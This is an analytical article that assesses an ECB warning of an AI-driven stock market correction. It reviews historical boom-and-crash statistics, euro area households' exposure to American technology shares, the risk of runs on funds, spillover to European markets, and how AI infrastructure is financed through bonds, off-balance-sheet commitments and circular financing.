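Stock markets doubled in a single year 72 times. Only three of those booms were followed by a loss of half the market's value the next year: Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994. After five years, 15% of the markets that had doubled were below half their level at the end of the boom, compared with about 6% of markets in general. Markets doubled over three years 460 times. In 4.6% of these cases the market halved in the following year, and in 10.4% it was down by half after five years, though it was about twice as likely to have doubled again. Goetzmann concludes that people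 who reason from a few famous crashes ignore how often booms of any kind end that way.

The crash rates of 53% and 10% are compatible because the two studies cover different markets and define a crash differently. A whole market is less volatile than one industry, since bad years for carmakers may be good years for drug companies. As for the definitions, suppose an index doubles from 100 to 200, climbs to 300 and then drops to 170. Greenwood and colleagues would call this a crash if it happened within two years, since prices fell 43% from the peak. Goetzmann compares 170 with 200 and finds a loss of 15%. By his definition, even the dot-com collapse was not a crash for the American market, which at the end of 2004 stood well above half its level at the end of 1999. His 10% therefore greatly understates how often investors suffer a painful fall.

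It is unclear which study fits AI better, because the AI-affected companies on the Bank of England's list make up so much of the S&P 500 that they behave partly like an industry and partly like the whole market. Their size also makes it hard for them to pass the industry test of beating the market by 100 points. If a group of companies starts as a third of the market and all other shares stand still, the group has to gain 150% to pass, because its own rise lifts the market by 50%. Most of the industries in the industry study were far smaller.

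Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, have since extended the count to 232 years of American prices, using an index of 100 large companies. They define a bubble strictly, as a boom after which prices give back the whole gain. They counted every month in which the market had risen by a given amount over the previous three years:

| Rise over three years | Months | Same rise again within five years | Whole gain lost within five years |
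|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

Goetzmann and colleagues write that further booms were more likely than full reversals at every threshold, but in their own figures reversals were slightly more common after the largest booms. They rightly warn against calculating precise odds from these numbers, because neighbouring months overlap and the bottom row of the table may describe only one or two historical events.

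The S&P 500 rose about 60%, from near 4,570 in early December 2023 to near 7,300 three years later. That puts the current boom in the first row, where the later outcomes were mostly good. The index would have to fall 37% to lose the whole gain.

They also repeated the industry study on data from 1871 to 1938 and again found that prices were flat on average after a boom. Among industries that had doubled in one year, they found that both another boom and a crash became more likely, because booming industries are more volatile, whereas Greenwood and colleagues had found that only the risk of a crash rose. A wider range of outcomes is a reason for an investor to hold less of an industry, but if only the risk of a crash has risen, that might be a reason to sell it.

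### Booms that ended well and technologies without one

Andersson and colleagues chose three well-known booms, which people remember because they ended in a crash. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this method to studying only Triple Crown winners, finding that they ate mostly oats, and concluding that oats make horses fast, even though the losers may have eaten oats too.

Looking only at booms that ended in crashes leaves out those that did not. The software industry met the conditions for a boom set by Greenwood and colleagues in August 1978, October 1992 and March 1999. Its shares gained another 128% in the two years after the first date and another 42% in the two years after the second, and crashed only after the third. Aircraft makers met the conditions four times between 1939 and 1976, and their shares never crashed within two years.

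*This Time Is Different*, another of Odlyzko's papers, puts investment in Britain's first railway boom, in the 1830s, at the equivalent, as a share of GDP, of about $2 trillion in the United States. Critics reasonably objected that promoters were extrapolating from a couple of successful lines, but the original investors earned more than the market, even though share prices collapsed before recovering. A warning like the August post's would have been right about the fall in prices, but investors who sold for good because of it would have missed the recovery.

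Some important technologies spread without any boom in shares. Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970 and found no boom and bust for the laser or polyester. The telephone is a borderline case. Bell shares doubled to $296 by March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, and were back above $200 by the end of the decade. Electric lighting set off a boom and bust in London in 1882 but none in Cleveland, where the same Brush system had been demonstrated three years earlier. Londoners could buy lighting shares on an exchange and had two weeks to pay, while in Cleveland a few wealthy businessmen held most of the shares and seldom sold.

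Goldfarb and Kirsch conclude that four factors make a bubble more likely, though none is strictly necessary: uncertainty about who will profit, companies that depend on the new technology alone, a persuasive story and inexperienced investors. The last two are partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if they find such a story and an influx of inexperienced investors. The comparison between London and Cleveland doesn't have that problem. It suggests that easy access to shares matters, and Europeans can now buy AI shares on their phones.

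*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* contains the count that best supports the August post. It covers 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000, and in 73% of cases shares in the companies behind them rose rapidly and then declined. The same rate for the S&P 500 would justify the word "likely", but shares in individual companies rise and fall much more than an index does. The shares that rose and fell still beat their benchmark from the beginning of the bubble to its end.

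### What "likely" can mean

Since 1950 the S&P 500 has fallen at least 10% from a peak about once every two years on average. A correction in this usual market sense is very likely within the next few years and would be just as likely without the AI boom, so the economists presumably mean a larger fall.

Based on the industry record, the odds of AI shares falling by 40% or more are roughly even, provided the boom is large enough to qualify for the comparison. Based on the American record, the odds of a fall that wipes out the whole market's gains of the past three years are closer to one in eight. Neither figure makes such a fall more likely than not, but both are high enough for an insurer or a pension fund to plan for.

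Andersson and colleagues could object that these counts mix booms in which stocks were cheap with booms in which they were expensive. A market that doubles from a low price has more room to keep rising than one with a CAPE ratio of 40, and Greenwood and colleagues found that crashes were more common when the ratio was rising. The objection is sound, but it leaves very few past cases to study, because before the present boom the ratio in Shiller's monthly data had passed 40 only in the dot-com years.

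## Euro area holdings and how losses would spread

If American technology shares fell by 30%, euro area households would lose about €130 billion on the holdings that Andersson and colleagues report. They would probably cut their spending by about €4 billion a year, which is small next to the euro area's yearly output of almost €16 trillion. The consequences would be severe only if the fall spread, either because funds had to sell other assets or because European shares, credit and hiring also weakened. There is little evidence that withdrawals would push funds holding large American technology shares into a spiral of selling. There is much better evidence that European shares would fall with American ones, and a general fall in share prices would cost households about ten times as much.

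### How the ECB finds out who owns what

The ECB's *Securities Holdings Statistics* cover bonds, listed shares and fund units, security by security. Most financial firms report what they own, but households do not, so their figures come from custodians, the banks that keep securities for their customers. The ECB publishes quarterly totals for each type of investor, at market value, two to three months after the quarter ends.

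On their own these records miss much of what a saver owns. If a household in Vienna buys an Irish exchange-traded fund (ETF) that copies the MSCI World, the statistics show a household that owns part of an Irish fund, and an Irish fund that owns Nvidia. "Look-through" data join the two records:

indirect holding of a share = fraction of the fund owned × the fund's holding of that share

If an ETF owns €500 million of Nvidia shares and Austrian households own 4% of the ETF, those households indirectly hold €20 million of Nvidia shares. When one fund owns another, statisticians have to repeat the calculation.

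Anacki, Aragonés and colleagues (2024), writing on the ECB's data portal, measured the foreign share of households' deposits, loans, bonds, listed shares and fund units. It was 2.8% when they treated funds based in the euro area as euro area investments, and 9.8% when they counted the assets inside those funds instead. In *Shifts in the portfolio holdings of euro area investors*, Carvalho and Schmitz (2021) found that investors use funds more for shares than for bonds. They suggest this is because distant share markets are costly to research, so investors pay funds to do it.

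Look-through may miss shares that a German investor keeps with a Swiss bank, although *The role of household investors in market downturns* (Baudino, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that such holdings are small. It also misstates the exposure of some ETFs, because it counts the shares they own, and these can be quite different from those in the American index they follow through a contract with a bank.

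### What the €440 billion covers

Reuters' *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts* (2026) applies the figure to the Magnificent Seven, which is the more likely reading. Andersson and colleagues write "US technology equities", which could include Oracle, Broadcom and hundreds of smaller companies. But they take the figure from look-through data in a chart titled "Euro area investors' Mag7 exposures", and they don't define any wider group of technology companies.

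The relevant half of the chart shows indirect exposures, so it seems to exclude any Apple or Tesla shares that households own directly. Including those would probably add a modest amount, since directly held listed shares from all countries make up 6% of euro area households' financial assets, according to the French fund managers' association (AFG, 2025).

The economists call insurers' and pension funds' exposures "significant" but give no figure in their text. Reuters puts them at about the same as households' exposure, which would mean roughly another €440 billion. Households would bear some of the losses on these holdings. With a unit-linked life insurance policy, for example, the insurer owns the fund units but the customer bears the loss.

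The data are for the third quarter of 2025, almost a year before the post. The S&P 500 ended that quarter near 6,690 and was about 9% higher on 4 December 2026. Households bought foreign shares and increased their purchases of funds that quarter, although they sold more listed shares than they bought, according to the ECB's *Euro area economic and financial developments by institutional sector* (2026). The €440 billion has therefore probably grown, unless the seven companies did much worse than the index.

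The €440 billion is still a small part of household wealth. It is a little over 1% of euro area households' financial assets, which total somewhat more than €30 trillion, and about 0.6% of their net wealth, which includes their homes and subtracts their debts. *Household Wealth* (D’Apice, Masala and colleagues, 2025) puts net wealth at €70.2 trillion in 2024, with housing making up about half of all assets. ING finds that 62% of households' liquid assets were still in bank deposits in 2025 and 23% were in investment funds.

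The savers the economists worry about are more exposed than averages suggest. In late 2025, about a quarter of a fund tracking the MSCI World was invested in the seven companies, so a saver with €20,000 in such a fund had about €5,000 in them and may not have known it. But many households own no funds. The campaign group Positive Money, using ECB data, reports that the richest 5% of households own about 44% of net wealth. Much of any loss would therefore fall on people who could bear it.

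### How much spending the loss would cost

A 30% fall would cost households €132 billion, based on the valuation in the data. According to the ECB, households saved €596 billion more than they invested in homes and other fixed assets in the year to September 2025. The loss would equal less than three months of that surplus.

When people lose wealth, they cut their spending by less than they lost. Economists call the cut per euro lost the marginal propensity to consume, and estimate it by comparing people or places that owned different amounts of shares before prices moved. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021) compared American counties. When share prices rose, employment and pay in local services such as restaurants grew more in counties whose residents owned more shares. Employment in industries that sell to the whole country did not, which suggests that local spending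 was the cause. They estimated that spending rises by 3.2 cents a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi (2020) used Swedish records of individual households' holdings and found that the marginal propensity to consume differed greatly between rich and poor households.

| Estimate | Spending cut per euro lost | Cut after a €132 billion loss | Share of GDP |
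|---|---|---|---|
| American counties | 3.2 cents | €4.2 billion | 0.03% |
| Sweden, wealthiest 30% | about 3 cents | €4 billion | 0.03% |
| Sweden, less wealthy half | 23 cents | €30 billion | 0.19% |

The bottom row would apply only if the less wealthy half of households owned all the shares, which is far from true. The upper rows may be too high for the euro area. Jiri Slacalek (2009) compared sixteen countries and found that spending barely responds to wealth in most of the euro area, where it is harder to borrow against a house or a portfolio. If insurers and pension funds lost another €132 billion and passed all of it on to savers, who reacted as Americans do, spending would fall by about €8 billion, or 0.05% of GDP.

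The exchange rate could change these sums by more than the choice of study. European savers own dollar assets, so

value in euros after the fall = value before × (1 − fall in share prices) × (1 + change in the dollar)

If American shares fell 30% and the dollar fell 10%, euro area households' holdings would keep 63% of their value (0.70 × 0.90), a loss of €163 billion. If investors instead rushed into dollars, as they did in 2008, and the dollar rose 10%, the loss would be €101 billion. In 2025 the weaker dollar alone reduced the value of American shares owned by euro area non-banks by about €150 billion, according to the ECB's May 2026 Review. Rising share prices offset that loss, but they would not do so in a correction.

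Insurers have some protection because EU rules require them to hold capital against a fall of about 39% in listed shares. Pension fund members cannot withdraw their pensions at will, so the funds cannot suffer an ordinary run, but they can still run short of cash. Many use derivatives to insure against a weaker dollar, and when the dollar rises they must immediately hand over cash, called margin, to the other side. The ECB reported that such payments on currency contracts rose substantially after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026. A pension fund could face these demands while its shares were falling.

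### When withdrawals force a fund to sell

A mutual fund promises to buy back its units at the day's value. Suppose a hundred investors each have €1 million in a fund, and half of them leave on Monday with their full €1 million. The fund must raise €50 million to pay them. If buyers will pay only 95% of Monday's prices, it must sell assets valued at about €52.6 million. The fifty investors who stayed bear the €2.6 million loss, which leaves them with €47.4 million, or about €950,000 each, before counting any fall in the value of the fund's remaining assets.

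Investors who understand this have a reason to leave before the others, even if they like the fund's holdings. Funds can weaken that incentive through swing pricing, which lowers the price they pay on days of heavy withdrawals. In the example, an investor who left would get about €950,000, and those who stayed would lose nothing on the sales. EU rules that took effect in 2026 require most open-ended funds to have at least two such tools ready.

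The size of the incentive depends on the discount. A 5% discount is possible for the bonds of a small, risky company during a panic, but hard to imagine for Nvidia shares. In 2025, investors traded more than $30 billion of them a day. If euro area households withdrew a tenth of their €440 billion, their funds would have to sell about €44 billion of shares, less than two days' trading in Nvidia alone. Prices could still fall steeply if investors worldwide sold at once. But the loop that Andersson and colleagues describe occurs when funds hold assets that are hard to sell, and the shares in a Magnificent Seven tracker are easy to sell.

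Itay Goldstein, Hao Jiang and David Ng (2017) found the same difference in American data. Investors leave corporate bond funds quickly after bad results, and even faster when the bonds are hard to trade. In share funds, good results attract money more strongly than bad results drive it away.

ETFs weaken the loop further, although the economists mention them together with mutual funds. An investor leaves an ETF by selling units to another investor on the stock exchange, and the fund sells nothing. If many people want to leave, the ETF's price drops below the value of the shares it owns. Specialist traders then buy the cheap units, exchange them with the fund for the underlying shares or their value, and keep the difference. Those shares still reach the market and add selling pressure, but the investors who left have already paid for this by accepting a lower price. In March 2020, some large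 American ETFs that own corporate bonds traded about 5% below the stated value of their holdings. Investors who sold at that discount bore the cost of selling, which in a mutual fund would have fallen on those who stayed.

Funds that use borrowed money are a more direct danger. In their study for the May 2026 Review, Baudino and colleagues mention "pockets of leverage in US tech stocks" and funds' small cash reserves. For example, a fund that promises twice the daily return of technology shares might have €100 of investors' money and €200 of exposure. If the shares fall 10%, its exposure drops to €180 and its investors' money to €80. It must then sell €20 of exposure that same day to get back to double, even if no investors leave.

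### What funds did in March 2020

The best evidence of a run on funds comes from the start of the pandemic. Antonio Falato, Itay Goldstein and Ali Hortaçsu (2021) found that American corporate bond funds lost about a tenth of their assets to withdrawals in February and March 2020, several times more than in any earlier episode. The funds sold their most liquid assets first. Yiming Ma, Kairong Xiao and Yao Zeng (2022) found that the selling pressure was heaviest in government bonds and high-quality corporate bonds, usually the safest part of the market. This supports the order of sales that Andersson and colleagues describe, which explains how trouble in one market spreads to another that is sound.

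In the euro area, funds did most of the net selling in the first quarter of 2020, with insurers a distant second, according to Carvalho and Schmitz. Every group of euro area investors except pension funds reduced its investment through funds. In the second quarter the funds bought back almost as much as they had sold. The ECB had launched a large bond-buying programme in March, so the rebound is weak evidence of how the funds would have managed without it.

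This selling hurt European shares more than American ones. Carvalho and Schmitz found that euro area investors moved from domestic shares to shares from outside the euro area, partly because American markets were doing better. In an AI correction, American shares would do worse than European ones, so the same tendency to favour the stronger market could help European shares.

In 2019 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) simulated a run in which investors withdrew between 5% and 10% of the assets of more than 6,000 bond funds within a week. Most funds could pay, but up to 40% of high-yield bond funds, which hold the debt of riskier companies, would have run out of liquid assets. In a 2021 ECB working paper, Matthias Sydow and colleagues modelled banks and funds together under a pandemic-sized shock. When they added funds to the model, forced sales lowered banks' capital ratios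 by about one further percentage point. Large euro area banks now have ratios of around 16%, so a loss of that size would hurt them but endanger few.

Banks also depend on non-banks for funding. The ECB warned in the foreword to its November 2026 Review that an AI correction could reach banks through their strong links with non-banks. As a group, euro area banks owe non-banks more than non-banks owe them, so a fund or pension scheme that needs cash may withdraw it from a bank.

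### Whether households would run

Households are now the largest domestic owners of euro area share funds and high-yield bond funds, and they have been calmer than professional investors. In a 2025 study of household investors, Baudino and colleagues compared funds by who owned most of their units. The study covered the ten days before and after the start of four sell-offs: the trade tensions of 2018, the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the American tariffs of April 2025. In all four, investors withdrew less from funds owned mostly by households. In 2018, withdrawals from mainly foreign-owned funds were larger than those from household-owned funds by about 0.9% of assets. In monthly data, households' investments were also about 40% less sensitive to a fund's performance than those of other investors. The method builds on earlier work co-written by Johannes Breckenfelder, one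 of the five economists who wrote the August post.

The ECB reported in May that the pattern held again when war broke out in the Middle East in 2026, but that this time insurers and pension funds, which had often been steadier, cut back in a similar way to investment funds.

The ECB's own data suggest that households are the investors least likely to set off the redemption loop, although the August post presents their €440 billion in funds as its start. The exceptions include households that invest through a fund of funds, a fund that buys other funds. These households did not have a stabilising effect in April 2025. Baudino and colleagues also used an AI model to classify about 1.8 million posts from a Reddit forum popular with speculators, and found that the mood there follows share prices more closely in times of stress. They consider such speculators a small group in the euro area.

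A more serious limitation is that the sell-offs studied in detail were short. The shares that fell in April 2025 recovered within weeks, so savers who did nothing soon recouped their losses. Nobody knows how people who bought their first ETF in 2021 would behave in the second year of a slump. After the dot-com crash, the number of Germans with shares or share funds fell from almost 13 million in 2001 to little more than 8 million in 2010. The ECB survey reported in Cyprus Mail's *Household stock market engagement in Europe remains low despite benefits* (2026) also suggests that many owners are not very attached to shares. Between 2020 and 2024, more than 20% of household shareholders left the market each year, while about 10% of non-investors entered. A slow exit like this would keep prices low for years, but it would not force a fund to sell everything in a week.

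When funds are forced to sell, other investors can usually buy at a low price. *Investment funds and euro disaster risk*, by Anaya Longaric, Cera and colleagues, finds that when markets begin to fear a disaster for the euro, funds sell the government bonds of weaker countries. Those countries' own banks buy the bonds at first, followed by insurers and households. Shares may not have such reliable buyers, since banks have less reason to own them.

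### Why European shares would probably fall too

Andersson and colleagues do not give a correlation between euro area and American shares. Yearly price changes in the S&P 500 and the Euro Stoxx 50 between 1999 and 2025 have a correlation of about 0.83, where 1 means that two series always move together in proportion and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. That figure comes from only 27 observations, but large falls also suggest that the two markets move together. The table shows how far each index dropped from its own peak to its own low.

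| Period | S&P 500 | Euro Stoxx 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | −49% | −66% |
| 2007–2009 | −57% | −60% |
| 2020 | −34% | −38% |
| 2022 | −25% | −25% |
| February–April 2025 | −19% | −17% |

European shares always fell in past US stock market crashes, and they did worse than American shares in the dot-com crash. Their lower valuations may offer less protection than they seem to.

People often say that correlations rise in a crisis. They do, but partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose European shares always move 0.8% for each 1% move in American shares, plus some movement of their own. Then

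correlation = 0.8 × U ÷ √((0.8 × U)² + E²)

U is the volatility of American shares and E is the volatility of the purely European part. If a typical daily move is 1% for U and 0.8% for E, the correlation is 0.71. If American volatility triples in a panic and nothing else changes, including the link between the markets, the correlation rises to 0.95. Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon (2002) corrected for this effect in the crash of 1987 and the crises in Mexico and Asia, and almost all of the apparent increase in correlations disappeared. However, François Longin and Bruno Solnik (2001) found that markets move together more closely in large falls than in large rises, so investing across several markets spreads risk less well in large falls.

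All five falls in the table either had causes that affected companies everywhere, such as a pandemic or rising interest rates, or coincided with trouble in Europe itself. That might not be true of a fall caused by a loss of faith in AI. On 27 January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap AI model frightened investors, Nvidia lost 17% and the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, but the STOXX Europe 600, a broad European index, lost only about 0.1%. One day is a very small sample, and the American market as a whole did not fall far either. Still, that day is the closest thing so far to a test of a pure AI shock, and most European shares held up.

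If European shares fall too, households would lose much more. The shares they hold directly make up 6% of their financial assets, or about €2 trillion. Funds were 15% of their financial assets at the end of 2025, according to the ECB, or about €5 trillion. If half of that is in shares, households own about €4.5 trillion of shares, and a 30% fall would cost them €1.35 trillion. If they cut annual spending by 3.2 cents for each euro lost, they would spend about €43 billion less a year, or 0.27% of GDP. Even this is probably too high, since directly held shares include the stakes of families that control large companies, such as LVMH, and these families would not cut their everyday spending.

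### Credit, confidence and jobs

The August post does not estimate how much a stock market fall would damage confidence, financing conditions or hiring. Financing is the least worrying of the three if only share prices fall, because few European firms rely on selling new shares. According to the ECB, European firms' equity financing grew by 0.7% in the year to September 2025, and their borrowing through loans grew by 2.2%.

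Baudino and colleagues warn that a worse mood among investors could spread from American technology shares to the shares and bonds of European firms. The effect on bonds matters more. Euro area firms have very roughly €1.7 trillion of bonds outstanding. If they replace a tenth of these each year and pay one percentage point more on the new ones, the extra interest is less than €2 billion in the first year. The damage would be much larger if investors refused to lend at all, or if firms cancelled projects rather than pay more.

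Reuters' *ECB says investment shift towards AI helps ease drag of uncertainty* (2026) reports an ECB estimate that uncertainty from wars and trade disputes lowered euro area growth by 0.4% between early 2025 and early 2026, as firms and households held back spending. That is about €63 billion, fifteen times the direct effect of a fall in technology shares. A stock market correction might frighten people less than a war, or more if it came with job losses. According to the same article, spending on intangible assets such as AI had held up better than other investment, but an AI correction would presumably hit that spending first.

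Chodorow-Reich and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in American share prices increases hours worked by at least 0.7% after two years if the central bank doesn't react. If the effect works equally in reverse, a 30% fall would reduce hours by about 1%. Euro area households own perhaps a quarter as many shares relative to output as Americans did in the period studied, so the same fall would reduce hours there by about 0.25%. These estimates include only the effect of shareholders spending less.

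The economists leave out trade. Goods exports to the United States are worth about 3% of euro area GDP. If an American recession cut those exports by a tenth, exporters would lose sales worth 0.3% of GDP, though GDP would fall by less because exporters also import parts. These estimates overlap because lost export sales are also one reason workers become anxious, so adding them up would count some of the damage twice.

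The years after share prices began to slump in 2000 give an idea of the total economic effect. Euro area growth slowed from almost 4% in 2000 to about 1% in 2002, and unemployment rose by about one percentage point between 2001 and 2004. The committee of economists that dates euro area recessions called this a prolonged pause in growth, not a recession. The slump in shares caused only part of this fairly mild downturn, as higher interest rates, oil prices and the attacks of September 2001 also contributed.

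### Europe's own technology companies

Europe had its own technology bubble in 2000. Germany's Neuer Markt, an exchange for young growth companies, lost about 96% of its value and closed in 2003. Deutsche Telekom's shares fell from more than €100 to less than €10. Telecoms companies across Europe had borrowed heavily to pay governments for mobile phone licences. Nokia, Deutsche Telekom and France Télécom were among the largest members of the Euro Stoxx 50, which helps explain why the index fell further than the S&P 500.

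Andersson and colleagues see nothing comparable today, so they think a home-grown crash is less likely. They cite lower valuations, rising productivity and the weight of "old economy" companies. They also cite rising markups (the gap between prices and costs) at information and communication firms, and euro area digital investment that grew more than three times as much as GDP over the past decade. The productivity figures are reassuring, but rising markups and fast-growing investment could also be signs of a boom. The comparison with GDP is not very informative in any case, because euro area GDP grew slowly and digital investment started from a low level.

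The economists' conclusion is still reasonable for the market as a whole, but some of Europe's largest companies supply equipment for the American AI boom. ASML, a Dutch company among the biggest in the Euro Stoxx 50, makes the machines that print advanced chips. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric supply power equipment for data centres. On the day of the DeepSeek scare, the broad European index hardly moved, but ASML fell 7%, Schneider Electric more than 9% and Siemens Energy about 20%. Their orders depend on how much Microsoft, Amazon and their competitors keep spending, and increasingly on how much those companies can borrow.

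## How AI investment is financed with debt

In the August post, Andersson and colleagues write about shares and say almost nothing about borrowing. The ECB covered borrowing in a section and two separate studies, called boxes, in its November 2026 Review. According to The Brussels Times, the ECB warned there that AI infrastructure increasingly depends on debt, so losses could spread beyond the share market if investors' mood changed.

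When share prices fall, shareholders lose money, but when a company can't repay its debts, its lenders lose money too, which is why borrowing mattered so much in earlier technology booms. If a start-up builds a data centre for $100 million, $80 million of it borrowed, and the data centre turns out to be worth only $50 million, the shareholders lose everything and the lender loses $30 million. The lender may then refuse loans to other customers, including some that have nothing to do with AI.

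The danger is greatest when the borrower is financially weak. Alphabet would still repay its bonds if its share price halved, because its advertising business earns far more than the company owes in interest. A start-up with one data centre and one tenant has no comparable income to help it repay its debt.

### How much the companies spend and borrow

Most of the spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the world's largest data centres. Early in 2026 the four biggest, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, announced plans to invest about $650 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. Their operations brought in just under $600 billion of cash in 2025. *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* (Colliander, 2026) reports the ECB's finding that investment in AI infrastructure exceeded operating cash flow at most hyperscalers in 2026. The hyperscalers had also sold more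 than $200 billion of bonds in the American market by mid-November.

Those bonds equal roughly 30% of the planned spending, so the companies' own cash still pays for most of it. The percentage is only a rough guide to borrowing for AI investment because some of the bonds replace old debts, the four companies are not the only hyperscalers, and other firms borrow to build data centres that the hyperscalers then rent.

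Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their debt to $350 billion by July (Dina, 2026, *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*). In the first part of the year, AI accounted for $140 billion of net new American corporate bonds with high credit ratings, nearly as much as the $146 billion for all other business combined. Among riskier bonds, it accounted for $21 billion, against $34 billion for everything else. These bond figures come from *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026), a paper for the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal.

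Whether the companies can afford this depends on future profits. In a letter of 6 November to two members of the European Parliament, Lagarde (2026) noted that analysts expect earnings per share in the S&P 500's technology sector to grow by about 45% a year for the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings would triple in three years. If earnings only doubled, most hyperscalers could still pay their debts easily but would have less reason to keep building, and the smaller companies that depend on their orders would be in more trouble.

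### Borrowing in euros

Hyperscalers now borrow in Europe too. Alphabet announced a €6 billion bond sale on 2 November, according to Marketplace's *Why Alphabet and other big tech firms are raising money in euros* (2026). *Big tech, big debt* (Vaz Cruz et al., 2026), published on the same ECB blog two weeks after the August post, covers this borrowing. Hyperscalers had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding. According to a summary of the post by Inderes, a Finnish investment research firm, that was only around 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices, but hyperscalers' share of new corporate bonds was close to 10%. Amazon and Alphabet had borrowed more in the euro bond market in 2026 than any other company outside finance, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*.

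Vaz Cruz and her colleagues worried less about default than about crowding out, where hyperscalers take money that might otherwise go to other borrowers. Index funds make this partly automatic. If the hyperscalers' weight in a bond index rises from 1% to 5%, a fund with €100 million tracking the index has to sell €4 million of other companies' bonds to buy theirs. A French water company might then pay more to borrow, even though its business hasn't changed. Arise News' *AI spending by US tech giants could squeeze euro bond market* reports that the post extended the concern to governments.

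In her letter, Lagarde wrote that AI companies' new bonds had so far had small, temporary effects on similar corporate bonds and no significant impact on government bond yields. Investors had absorbed the new bonds smoothly. She added that AI companies will probably borrow much more in the coming years, with uncertain effects.

*Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026), the second of the ECB's November boxes, is about the investors who buy these bonds. Hyperscalers' bonds are a small share of the whole market but, as Colliander reports, nearly 8% of highly rated euro bonds with more than ten years to run. Insurers and pension funds like such long-term bonds because they have promised payments decades ahead. ECB staff have found early evidence that these investors hold slightly more hyperscaler bonds than the market average, which could leave them exposed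 if everyone wants to sell at once.

Long-term bonds can lose a lot of value even if the borrower doesn't default. If a bond pays 4% a year and investors begin to demand 5%, its price falls by about 4% if it matures in five years and by about 12% if it matures in twenty. But even a 12% loss on all €40 billion would be about €5 billion, spread across investors worldwide. Euro area insurers and pension funds together own roughly €13 trillion of assets. The market for these euro bonds is a sign of where the borrowing is heading, but it is currently too small to cause much damage by itself.

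### Commitments that do not count as debt

*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga et al., 2026), the other November box, examines the filings of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. It finds more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026, well above the liabilities on the companies' balance sheets, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A day earlier, the Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method.

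The Federal Reserve's total has three parts:

- leases that a company has signed for data centres not yet in use, which American accounting rules keep off the balance sheet until the building opens
- take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer must pay for electricity, chips or computing capacity even if it doesn't need them
- residual value guarantees, under which a tenant promises to compensate the owner if a building is worth less than an agreed amount when the tenant leaves

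These promises resemble debt because the company must pay even if its income falls. But $4 trillion of commitments is much less worrying than $4 trillion of loans, because the payments are spread over many years and the company gets chips or computing power in return. The total may also count some projects more than once. If Anthropic promises to rent computing from Google, and Google promises to buy the necessary chips from Broadcom, the total can include both promises, even though Google will pay Broadcom partly with Anthropic's money.

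Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can finance a data centre with debt owed by a separate entity. Meta set up a joint venture, a special-purpose vehicle whose only business is this site. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture borrowed $27 billion to build the site, which Meta will rent. The first lease lasts only four years, but Meta can renew it and has guaranteed part of the site's value for the first sixteen years. The lenders therefore rely on Meta almost as much as if they had lent to it directly.

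Investors who look only at Meta's own bonds will underestimate how much debt depends on Meta. Analysts at Barclays, cited in the Financial Times' *It's not just SpaceX*, say investors should consider the joint venture's $27 billion of bonds alongside the $55 billion that Meta itself sold over the previous year. The joint venture accounts for a third of the $82 billion total. A fund that owns both kinds of bond may look more diversified than it is.

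Puga and her colleagues compare the shift to debt with the dot-com and subprime bubbles. Lichtenberg illustrates the subprime comparison with Citigroup, which had used off-balance-sheet vehicles to invest in mortgage securities and other debt. In December 2007, Citigroup took $49 billion of the vehicles' assets onto its own balance sheet to prevent a fire sale. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects the debt to appear on balance sheets more gradually and credit ratings to worsen.

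The comparison is too gloomy because the vehicles are financed differently. Citigroup's vehicles bought long-term assets with debt they had to refinance every few months, so they were in trouble as soon as lenders stopped renewing it. Hyperion's bonds run for more than twenty years. Its lenders could lose money, but they can't demand it back at short notice.

Investors already treat some of this debt as riskier than its rating implies. Hyperion's bonds are rated A+, well above the middle of the scale, yet they paid 6.58% when the venture sold them in 2025, about a percentage point more than similarly rated companies were paying to borrow long-term. The ECB also found that the extra yield on hyperscalers' own bonds has risen compared with other companies of the same rating, especially on long bonds. It sees this as a possible sign that investors think the rating agencies are too generous.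 Much of the extra yield may simply reflect the volume of bonds being sold, because a company that sells a great many has to offer a higher yield to find enough buyers. Lagarde makes the same point about the hyperscalers.

### When a supplier pays its own customer

Chipmakers often give or lend AI developers and cloud companies the money to buy their chips, an arrangement called circular financing. Nvidia, for example, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave.

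Suppose an AI developer earns $2 billion a year from people who use its models. A chipmaker buys $8 billion of new shares in the developer, which then spends all $10 billion on the chipmaker's products. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, the chipmaker's year looks like this:

| | Reported profit | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | +$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Cost of making them | −$3 billion | −$3 billion |
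| Shares bought in the developer | 0 | −$8 billion |
| Total | +$7 billion | −$1 billion |

The chipmaker reports a profit of $7 billion but has less cash than before because it spent $8 billion on its stake in the developer. An investor who sees $10 billion of sales may conclude that demand for AI is five times what users have paid. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and its best customer.

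Share prices can inflate profits further. If the chipmaker already owns a tenth of the developer, and new investors raise the developer's value from $100 billion to $150 billion, the chipmaker can report a $5 billion gain without selling anything. Puga and her colleagues found that Alphabet's and Amazon's "other income" includes such gains on their stakes in Anthropic.

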